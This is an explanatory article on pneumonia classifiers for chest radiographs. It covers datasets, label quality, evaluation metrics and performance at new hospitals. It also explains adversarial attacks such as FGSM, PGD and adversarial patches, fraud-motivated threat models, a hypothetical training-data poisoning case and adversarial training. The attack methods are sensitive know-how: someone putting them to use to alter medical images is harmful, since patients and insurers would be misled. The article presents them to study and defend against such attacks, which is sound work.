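# Adversarial training for pneumonia classification from chest radiographs, and whether its robustness carries over to hospitals

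## Pneumonia classifiers and the images they learn from

A pneumonia classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a chest radiograph and returns a number for how strongly the image suggests pneumonia. It can fail in two different ways. Someone may reverse its answer by altering the image too slightly for a person to see, or it may make more mistakes at a new hospital than it did where its developers trained it. Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images altered to mislead it, is a remedy for the first failure. It is much less clear whether it also helps with the second. That depends largely on what the classifier learned to recognise, which in turn depends on the images and labels its developers gave it.

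### Pneumonia on a radiograph

Pneumonia is an infection that inflames the lung and fills its small air sacs with pus or fluid. Fluid absorbs more X-rays than air, so the affected region appears as a lighter patch, which radiologists call an opacity. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* (Siddiqi and Javaid, 2024) notes that radiographs are less sensitive to pneumonia than computed tomography (CT) or ultrasound. Most clinical guidelines still treat the radiograph as the standard test. It is cheap and widely available, and it delivers about a seventieth of the radiation of a chest CT.

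An opacity on a chest radiograph is not enough to diagnose pneumonia, because bleeding or fluid that has leaked into the lung for other reasons (oedema) can look much the same. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, explain that physicians need clinical information and laboratory values to tell these conditions apart. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, call pneumonia "a clinical diagnosis" and include it among their image labels only to mark radiographs that suggest infection. This limits the accuracy of any classifier that receives only the image, since it gives the same score to two patients with identical radiographs even if one has a fever and the other has heart failure.

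In frontal radiographs, X-rays pass through the patient either from back to front, the posterior-anterior (PA) view, or from front to back, the anterior-posterior (AP) view. Staff use portable machines, which take AP images, for patients too ill to go to the scanner. Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) point out in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* that the view changes the relative size of organs in the image, and that portable machines may print words such as "PORTABLE" on it. The image therefore contains visible signs of the view, and the view carries information about how sick the patient is.

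The relation between view and pneumonia differs from one image collection to the next. *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* reports that radiologists annotating a set for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) marked a suspicious opacity in 5,492 of 13,555 AP images (41%) but in only 1,614 of 16,129 PA images (10%). Janizek and colleagues found the opposite pattern in images from Stanford, where 2.1% of AP images and 3.9% of PA images had the pneumonia label. A network that learned from the Stanford images to treat the PA view as a sign of pneumonia would therefore be misled by the view in the RSNA set.

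### From image to score

The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the image in layers, with each layer filtering the output of the one before. A common choice is DenseNet-121, starting with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Reusing weights in this way, called transfer learning, helps because well-labelled medical images are scarce.

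Janizek and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. They removed the network's last layer, which sorted photographs into ImageNet's categories, and replaced it with a layer that has one output for each radiographic finding. A sigmoid function turns each raw output *z* into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Every finding has its own sigmoid, so one image can score high for pneumonia and for oedema at once. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the binary cross-entropy,

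loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 for an image that carries the label and 0 for one that does not. With natural logarithms, a pneumonia image costs the network 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Although they cared only about pneumonia, Janizek and colleagues trained on all 13 findings, because doing so improved the pneumonia score significantly. They set aside 5% of the training data for validation, divided by patient so that nobody's images fell on both sides, and stopped once the loss on those images had failed to improve for three passes through the data.

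Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same method in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, shrinking every image to 224 × 224 pixels. A chest radiograph typically measures about 2,000 × 3,000 pixels, so the network's input has less than 1% as many pixels as the original.

The program flags an image if its score is above a threshold, which people choose according to how the program will be used. To simulate a screening task, Zech and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 95% of the pneumonia images in each test set.

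### The datasets and their labels

Research on these classifiers leans on a handful of public collections. In the table a "study" is one examination, which may include several images.

| Dataset | Images | Origin | Who or what assigned the label | Share labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center | Software that reads reports | 1.2% of images |
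| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital | Software that reads reports | 2.4% of training studies, a further 8.3% uncertain |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Software that reads reports | 6.9% of training studies, a further 7.8% uncertain |
| RSNA | 30,000 | A selection from the NIH images | Radiologists | 24% of images (suspicious opacity) |
| Guangzhou | 5,856 | Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center | Physicians | 73% of images |

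The developers of the three largest collections labelled the images by running software over the reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care, rather than having radiologists label each image. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, were the first to do this at such a scale, for the collection that grew into ChestX-ray14. Their software searches a report for disease names and uses hand-written grammatical rules to discard mentions that the radiologist negated or doubted. Two annotators marked up 900 reports to check it. Of the software's pneumonia labels, 88.9% were correct (its precision), and it found 87.3% of the reports that should have had one (its recall). On a public set of reports from Indiana, the precision for pneumonia was only 44.4%, although that set contains few pneumonia cases.

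Irvin and colleagues kept doubtful mentions and labelled them "uncertain". A report that describes a pattern "seen with an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change" gets this label for pneumonia. In CheXpert, uncertain pneumonia labels outnumber positive ones by more than three to one, the highest ratio of any of the 14 categories. Anyone who trains on the data has to decide how to treat them. Counting them all as positive would raise the share of pneumonia from 2.4% to 10.8%, and counting them as negative would train the network to classify thousands of suspicious images as clear. Irvin and colleagues compared several such policies, but on five other findings, so their results give no direct guidance for pneumonia.

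*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset assembled from patients who had come through one emergency department. A third of its images come from portable AP examinations, taken at the bedside, and its labels come from the CheXpert software and a second tool, NegBio. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) includes a radiologist's reading of 687 Boston reports, which allows a rough comparison of the CheXpert software's accuracy at Stanford and in Boston. The comparison uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for perfect labelling. The software scored 0.99 at Stanford and 0.96 in Boston for detecting that a report mentions pneumonia, but 0.82 at Stanford and 0.47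 in Boston for recognising that the radiologist was unsure. The two samples were drawn differently, so the gap is not exact, but it suggests that labelling software can lose accuracy at a new hospital.

The labels in the RSNA set come from radiologists instead of text-mining software. Shih and colleagues recruited 18 radiologists, who drew boxes around any opacity that would make pneumonia a possibility in a patient with cough and fever. The radiologists had neither the patient's history nor a lateral view, so they had to assume these symptoms. Their labels therefore describe the image better than the text-mined ones, but they don't prove that the patient had pneumonia. The readers also disagreed often. Three radiologists read each of 4,527 images, and in 30% of those a further expert had to settle the category or a box that only one reader had drawn.

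The organisers chose half of the 30,000 images because the NIH software had labelled them pneumonia, infiltration or consolidation. The radiologists marked only 7,106 of the 30,000 as suspicious, so they did not see possible pneumonia in at least half of the images the software had flagged. The 24% in the table therefore reflects how the organisers picked the images and is a poor measure of how common the disease is. The release for the machine-learning challenge is slightly smaller, with 8,851 normal images, 11,821 showing some other abnormality and 6,012 showing pneumonia, according to *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays*.

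The Guangzhou set, which Kermany and colleagues released, poses a much narrower task. It has no third category for other lung disease, so a classifier never has to tell pneumonia from oedema. All its patients were between one and five years old. *Pneumonia Detection on chest X-ray images* (2023) lists 1,341 normal and 3,875 pneumonia images for training, 234 and 390 for testing, and only 16 images for validation. *Taylor-Series Expanded Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) reports that two physicians graded the images and a third checked the evaluation set, and it describes all the images as AP views. To make PneumoniaMNIST, part of *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) cropped each of Kermany's 5,856 images to a central square and shrank it to 28 × 28 pixels, with 4,708 images for training, 524 for validation and 624 for testing. The small format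 makes experiments fast but discards most of the detail that a radiologist would look at.

### How researchers measure performance

Suppose a classifier scores five radiographs. The two with pneumonia get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three without it get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Prevalence, the share of images with the disease, is 2 in 5 (40%). With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags the images at 0.9 and 0.6. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that it flags, here 1 of 2 (50%). Specificity is the share of images without the disease that it does not flag, here 2 of 3 (67%). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would increase sensitivity to 100%, and raising it to 0.7 would increase specificity to 100%, but no threshold would achieve both.

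The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The five radiographs form six positive-negative pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with the positive image at 0.4 and the negative at 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. On the NIH images, Wang and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.66 for pneumonia in 2017. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* that CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 that became a standard point of comparison, reached 0.77. Both figures measure agreement with text-mined labels, some of which are wrong.

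The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. Halving all five scores would leave the AUC at 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would then miss both pneumonias. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 images with a score near 0.2, about 20 should show pneumonia; if only 5 do, the classifier overstates the risk fourfold. The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, and 0 is ideal. For the five radiographs it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.156, and halving the scores worsens it to 0.209.

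Prevalence can make a classifier look better on some of these measures than it is. Without using the images at all, a program that called every NIH image negative would be right 98.8% of the time, and one that gave every image a score of 0.012 would have a Brier score of about 0.012. On the Guangzhou test images, always answering "pneumonia" yields 62.5% accuracy. Accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows the make-up of the test set. The same is true of positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that really show the disease.

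### Internal and external tests

An internal test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images, and an external test uses patients from other hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained a classifier on NIH images and measured an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients. The AUC fell to 0.695 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and was 0.725 at Indiana University. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence interval was wide (0.644 to 0.807), and the test could not show whether the AUC had held steady or dropped by 0.10.

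Calibration worsened far more. A slope of 1 on a plot of observed against predicted risk indicates agreement. Across the hospital pairings, the slopes ranged from 0.047, for a model trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on NIH images, to 10.4, for a model trained on NIH images and tested on Mount Sinai images. Pneumonia was labeled on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so each model had learned a pneumonia rate far from the rate at the other site.

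The RSNA images come from the NIH collection, so training a classifier on one and testing it on the other is not an external test. The labels are new, but the images come from the same hospital and possibly the same patients. Training on CheXpert and testing on MIMIC-CXR is a cleaner test. Janizek and colleagues chose this pair partly because the same software labelled both datasets, which removes labelling as a source of difference to the extent that the software works equally well in both places.

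External test data are harder to find for the newest systems. In a June 2026 review of the field, Matsuo and colleagues describe a move from single-purpose classifiers to general models that pair an image encoder with a language model and can draft reports or answer questions about a radiograph. One of these models, *CXR-LLaVA*, learned from 592,580 frontal images pooled from public sources, including NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so none of these datasets can test how well it performs at an unfamiliar hospital. Other developers are adding information that the image lacks. For example, the classifier in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses the patient's vital signs along with the radiograph. Matsuo and colleagues still list limited generalisation across institutions as an unsolved problem, and they find that clinics have adopted these tools more slowly than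 their developers expected.

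## Small worst-case changes and ordinary degradation of an image

A radiograph rarely reaches a classifier in perfect condition. The exposure may be too low, the detector adds noise, the patient may move, and the archive may compress the file. Such unintended degradation is called corruption. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny, deliberate change to the pixels, computed to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size this change may have.

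Corruption arises without regard to the classifier, so researchers usually measure its average effect over many images and several kinds of damage. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to fool a particular classifier, so they measure the worst result that a change within a set limit can produce. The same operation, such as rotation, can be either. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) that rotating an image to a specific angle can be enough to fool a modern network. A rotation caused by a patient standing slightly askew is ordinary corruption, because nobody chose the angle to cause an error.

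### The worst change within a budget

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, define the adversarial perturbation δ* as the solution of a maximisation:

δ* = arg max *L*(*y*, *f*(*x* + δ)), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier and *L* the loss, such as binary cross-entropy. Among all changes δ that fit the budget, δ* gives the highest loss. It lowers the pneumonia score as far as the budget allows if the radiograph shows pneumonia, and otherwise raises the score as far as possible.

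The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary distance between the two images with each pixel treated as a coordinate. Changing four pixels by 0.01 each gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.02. Changing one pixel by 0.02 makes both norms 0.02. An L∞ budget allows a slight change to every pixel, while an L2 budget also lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Most experiments on radiographs use L∞.

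How large a change ε allows depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε = 1 is one grey level, but if they run from 0 to 1, it would allow an attacker to replace the whole image. Many researchers avoid the ambiguity by writing ε as a fraction such as 4/255, which is four grey levels.

### Why an invisible change can reverse the answer

A linear classifier shows the mechanism. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum, called the logit, through the sigmoid function to get a score. Suppose the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The classifier gives a pneumonia image a score of 0.80 (a logit of 1.39). The budget is ε = 0.005 in the L∞ norm, so each pixel can change by at most 0.005, a little more than one grey level out of 255.

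To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.005 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then lowers the logit by only 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, but all 50,176 pixels together lower it by 2.51. The logit falls to −1.12, and the score falls from 0.80 to about 0.25.

If a faulty detector instead changes every pixel by the same 0.005, up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change in the logit is 0.00005 × √50,176, or about 0.011, which moves the score by roughly 0.002. The worst-case change is 224 times larger, because aligned contributions grow in proportion to the number of pixels, while random ones grow only in proportion to its square root, which here is 224. To bring the score below 0.5, random noise of this size would have to change the logit by about 124 standard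 deviations from the mean change. This is why Finlayson and colleagues could write that adversarial noise has a near-zero probability of occurring by chance.

With the same numbers, the attacker does not need to know every weight, because getting the sign right for about 78% of the pixels is enough to bring the score down to 0.5. A more visible change is also not necessarily more harmful. Turning one pixel from black to white would leave a dot that a person might notice, but it would shift the logit by only 0.01.

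Deep networks are not linear, but they contain many linear operations. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to this near-linear behaviour in a very high-dimensional space.

### How attacks search for the worst change

An attacker can read which way to move each pixel directly from the weights of a linear classifier. In a deep network the best direction depends on the image, so the attacker finds it by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Developers use the same calculation in training, but the attacker holds the network fixed and changes the image.

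The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. It moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

*x*_adv = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*)

FGSM finds the exact worst case for the linear classifier above, but it may miss the worst case for a deep network because the gradient changes between the original image and the altered one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe the procedure. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, the attacker sets it back to the limit. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the procedure, often 10 to 50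 times:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*ₜ)))

Rao and colleagues compared the two methods on CheXpert images, using networks that classify six labels, none of which is pneumonia. They computed the perturbations on a DenseNet-121, then tested that network and three other convolutional networks on the altered images. The table gives the mean AUC over the six labels.

| Attack computed on DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception v3 |
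|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.827 |
| FGSM | 0.298 | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.492 |
| PGD | 0.027 | 0.280 | 0.335 | 0.452 |

After the PGD attack, the DenseNet-121 ranked nearly every pair of images in the wrong order. The other networks also dropped below chance, although the attacker had not used them. Perturbations thus transfer between networks, but how well depends on which two networks are involved. PGD images computed on a ResNet-50 reduced the DenseNet-121's AUC to 0.161, while those computed on an Inception v3 left it at 0.547.

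PGD still requires choices, such as the step size and the number of steps, and poor choices weaken the attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices by running four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the network's answer. The fourth uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. With AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, Mouton and colleagues reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to 0.04% or less on five small medical image sets, including PneumoniaMNIST.

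None of these attacks is certain to find the true maximum, so robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked images, is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst-case change. A better attack can lower the measured value.

### Who could alter a radiograph, and why

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the network, and usually makes perturbations on a substitute network and relies on them to work on the target too.

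In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 to detect pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, in NIH radiographs. Its accuracy was 94.9% before the attacks. Twenty steps of PGD with ε = 0.02 and full access to the network reduced it to 0%. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network of the same design reduced it to 15.1%.

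They also tested an adversarial patch, a conspicuous square that an attacker computes once and can then add to any image without having seen that image beforehand. Unlike a small worst-case change, the patch is easily visible. It reduced accuracy to 0% when the attacker had full access to the network and to 9.7% without that access. As a control, they pasted in a patch from a real image that the network had scored very high for the opposite answer. The AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, but accuracy held at 92.1% because few of the radiographs showed a pneumothorax.

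Finlayson and colleagues stress financial motives most. In the United States, insurers pay according to diagnosis and procedure, and some providers already "upcode", billing for more expensive care than they provided. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. They expect insurers to start requiring a classifier to confirm the diagnosis from an image before paying. A positive chest radiograph can justify a CT scan, a biopsy or surgery, so a dishonest provider would have a reason to turn a negative result into a positive one, and an insurer might want to do the opposite. A company running a drug trial could alter post-treatment images to make the drug look effective.

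Finlayson and colleagues argue that submitting another patient's radiograph is easier to catch than slightly perturbing the real one. Radiographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation preserves the features that identify the patient. It is also hard to expose in borderline cases, since radiologists already disagree about those. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) similarly concludes that small bounded noise is a more feasible attack than cruder manipulation of the image, because it is certain to look realistic.

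Critics reply that attackers are unlikely to have the access they need. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has a particular hospital's model and data. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines an attack on a different kind of health-care model and finds that the attacker would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the model entirely. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes another option for an insider. In its hypothetical case, someone with access to the image archive corrupts the training data of a pneumonia network so that the network misses the disease in certain groups of patients. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues themselves knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and a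 review of clinical AI, *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, called the danger "somewhat theoretical at present".

Much of this disagreement depends on who runs the classifier. The critics are persuasive about a hospital that runs one on its own radiographs to help its own doctors, because an outsider would have to break in and an insider has simpler ways to do harm. If an insurer or a regulator runs the classifier, the person who submits the image already has legitimate access to it and may profit from the result. The remaining obstacle is not knowing the model. Attackers can partly overcome this by developing the change on a substitute model, but Finlayson and colleagues tested a favourable case, in which the substitute had the same design and was trained on the same collection. They also propose storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture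 to reveal later tampering, which would be a further obstacle.

### Why published robustness figures disagree

Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed articles on attacks against chest radiograph classifiers. Each article used only one radiograph dataset, nine tested a single network design, and nine reduced the task to two classes. Only five considered an attacker with less than full access. Fourteen used attacks that could have been strong, but ran them with few steps and small budgets. Such studies can show that a given network is vulnerable, but not how vulnerable radiograph classifiers are in general or which of two networks is safer.

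Ghamizi and colleagues' own experiment covered 18 diseases, seven models and three datasets: NIH, CheXpert and PadChest (160,000 radiographs). Six of the models were DenseNet-121 networks trained on different data, and the seventh was a ResNet. Since one radiograph can show several diseases, they measured how many of a network's *k* highest-ranked findings matched the true ones.

Which network looked most robust under PGD with ε = 1/255 and 25 steps depended on the measure. The NIH-trained network still ranked a correct finding first on 13.78% of NIH images, compared with 1.62% for the CheXpert-trained network. When the measure was the top three findings, the PadChest-trained network did best at 34.94%, and the NIH-trained network scored 21.41%.

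Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of a 100% success rate for PGD are far from true. Their figures support this less firmly than they suggest, because they do not compare them with the same networks' accuracy on unaltered images. Perturbations computed on any of the other five DenseNets reduced the NIH-trained network's accuracy to 15.7% to 15.8%, almost the same as with perturbations computed on the network itself. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attack harmed the network it was computed on far more than the others. One possible explanation for the difference is that Ghamizi and colleagues' networks often ranked a wrong finding first even before any attack.

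Some of their results also show that the attack did not find the worst case. As they enlarged the budget, top-one robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. The loss that the attack maximised may also have been a poor proxy for errors in the top-ranked finding. They then tried an attack that steers the network towards diseases that rarely occur together with its original answer. The NIH-trained network's top-one accuracy fell from 13.78% under the first attack to 2.69% under this one, so the first attack had overstated its robust accuracy about fivefold.

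The same warning sign appeared in Rao and colleagues' results. With 40 steps of PGD, the AUC on attacked images began to rise again when ε reached 0.3, the value they used for their main comparison. They do not state the pixel scale for that value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.3 is about 77 grey levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. If they first standardised the images, as is customary for ImageNet networks, it is about 17. The table above is therefore good evidence that PGD is stronger than FGSM and that perturbations transfer, but poor evidence about changes too small to see.

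*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), by Ma, Niu and colleagues, examined whether medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, using retinal photographs, chest radiographs and close-up images of skin. According to the summary in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the medical networks were more vulnerable and their loss rose more steeply around each image, which corresponds to larger weights in the linear example. Ma, Niu and colleagues suspected that the networks were too complex for the task and that the intricate texture of medical images also contributed. The altered medical images were nevertheless easier for a detector to identify than altered photographs, because common attacks tend to place much of the change outside the region that matters for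 the diagnosis.

Researchers disagree about how the number of labels affects vulnerability. Ghamizi and colleagues report that PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time in all of Ma and colleagues' radiograph tests, and that vulnerability fell slightly as the number of labels grew from two to four. Ghamizi and colleagues hold that classifiers with many labels are much easier to attack. Curl and colleagues suggest that multiple labels hinder the transfer of attacks between convolutional networks. These claims need not conflict, since each depends on what counts as a success. A classifier with 18 labels is easier to attack than one with a single label if changing any one answer is enough, but harder if all 18 must change.

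Curl and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget. The datasets included CheXpert and three sets of other medical images. Some of the networks were convolutional, and others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. On CheXpert, attacks on convolutional networks succeeded 79.6% of the time with full access and 52.8% of the time when transferred. For vision transformers, both figures were 100%.

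The attacks' success rate hardly changed with the size of the perturbation. For attacks with full access to the model, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% for convolutional networks across all four datasets as the maximum perturbation grew from 2/255 to 32/255. Curl and colleagues take this to mean that success is largely independent of how much an attack distorts the image, and they recommend reporting distortion alongside success.

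The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment gives it weak support. It used networks with ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images, so the networks had no way to learn the diseases. Every wrong answer after the perturbation also counted as a successful attack. A network that was already wrong on most images would therefore have a high and nearly constant success rate even if the attacks did nothing. Counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack would rule this out.

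### Corruption

Corruption occurs in hospitals every day, even without an attack, and it can be far larger than an adversarial perturbation yet do less harm. If the linear classifier from the earlier example gives a uniformly mid-grey image a logit of 0, reducing the radiograph's contrast by 20% shrinks the logit by only a fifth, from 1.39 to 1.11. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, although the white pixels move by 0.1, twenty times the budget in that example. Gaussian noise, which adds a random bell-curve amount to each pixel, has a similarly mild effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically leave the score between 0.76 and 0.83.

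Real networks can be much more fragile than this. Their filters respond to edges and fine texture, which noise or blur alters across the whole image, so developers have to measure the effect of corruption rather than infer it from a simple model. The MedMNIST-C benchmark is designed for this. It contains test images from MedMNIST, the family of small datasets that includes PneumoniaMNIST, altered by contrast changes, Gaussian noise, blur, JPEG compression and other transformations. Mouton and colleagues average a network's performance over these altered versions to get a single figure they can compare with its performance on the clean images.

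The benchmark makes corruption repeatable and lets researchers compare networks under identical conditions, but it is a simplification. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested artificial corruptions on small images (32 × 32 pixels), and that independently collected data would be a valuable further test. Images that small have little fine detail for blur or compression to remove. Blurring a test set also leaves its patients, labels and disease frequency unchanged, so the blurred images can represent a badly adjusted machine at a new hospital but not the hospital's different patients.

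In 2026 researchers ran a test closer to practice, with pneumonia as the only target and frontal radiographs from CheXpert. They kept only images labeled definitely positive or definitely negative for pneumonia, in equal numbers. They used about 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, with no patient in more than one part. They trained a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet101V2, on four versions of the images: unprocessed, enhanced, masked to show only the lungs, and enhanced then masked. They then tested each of the twelve classifiers on test images degraded in seven ways: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, low contrast, underexposure, rotation, clipped anatomy and JPEG compression.

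The vision transformer did best on the degraded images, with a mean AUC of 0.688. Its mean area under the precision-recall curve, which tracks the share of flagged images that are correct as the threshold changes, was 0.645. Because half the images showed pneumonia, guessing would give about 0.5 on this measure too. Gaussian noise lowered performance the most overall, although it has little effect on the linear classifier.

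Preprocessing helped, but no single method helped every network. The vision transformer was most robust with enhanced images, and the two convolutional networks were most robust with masked ones. In each of the three families, the classifier trained on unprocessed images had the highest AUC on clean validation data but was not the most robust to degradation. Developers usually choose the classifier that performs best on clean data, which would have been the wrong choice for degraded images in every family.

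The test was easier than hospital use would be, because it left out images with uncertain labels and took both training and test images from Stanford. Its results also don't show how well a network resists adversarial perturbations. A network that tolerates blur may still fail under an adversarial change of one grey level, because blur isn't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. It is less clear whether adversarial training helps with ordinary degradation. Training a network to withstand the worst small change might also make it more robust to larger changes that aren't designed to fool it, or it might use up capacity on a threat that few hospitals face.

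## Training on worst-case perturbations

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on the images as they come. Adversarial training lowers its average loss on the most damaging version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. Madry and colleagues wrote this as a single objective in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} *L*(*y*, *f*_θ(*x* + δ)) ]

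Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, a search for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. A developer cannot solve the two in sequence, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst.

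### One training step

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) trained networks this way on CheXpert radiographs in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. They used batches of 64 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and set ε = 0.005, about 1.3 grey levels out of 255.

Each training step begins with the attack, which holds the weights fixed and runs ten PGD iterations with a step size of 0.0025. Two iterations are enough to move a pixel value to its limit, and the other eight let it move back if the gradient changes sign.

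The program then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them, as in ordinary training. The images keep their original labels, since a radiograph that shows pneumonia still shows it after a change of one grey level. Treating the perturbation as a constant is sound if PGD has found the true maximum, because by Danskin's theorem the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the slope at the maximising perturbation. PGD may miss that maximum, so the network trains against the worst change the attack found. The attack then starts again on the next batch, using the updated weights.

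PGD training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Ten steps and one update take eleven of these double passes per batch instead of one. Han and colleagues also trained on the unaltered images, which adds a twelfth. With 191,027 radiographs in batches of 64, going through the data once takes about 36,000 double passes rather than 3,000. Replacing PGD with the single-step FGSM would cut the twelve double passes per batch to three, but the network would then train against a much weaker attack.

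Many developers also train on unaltered images to protect accuracy on them. Rao and colleagues first trained a DenseNet-121 on unaltered images alone for six passes through the data. They then trained it on a weighted sum of two losses, with 60% of the weight on the loss for unaltered images and 40% on the loss for images altered by PGD with ε = 4/255.

### TRADES and its weight β

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), divides the objective differently:

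min_θ E[ *L*(*y*, *f*_θ(*x*)) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(*f*_θ(*x*) ‖ *f*_θ(*x* + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, to compare the network's outputs before and after the perturbation. For a single finding with score *p* before and *q* after, it is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). The label *y* appears only in the first term, so the second is zero whenever the perturbation leaves the score unchanged, even if that score is wrong.

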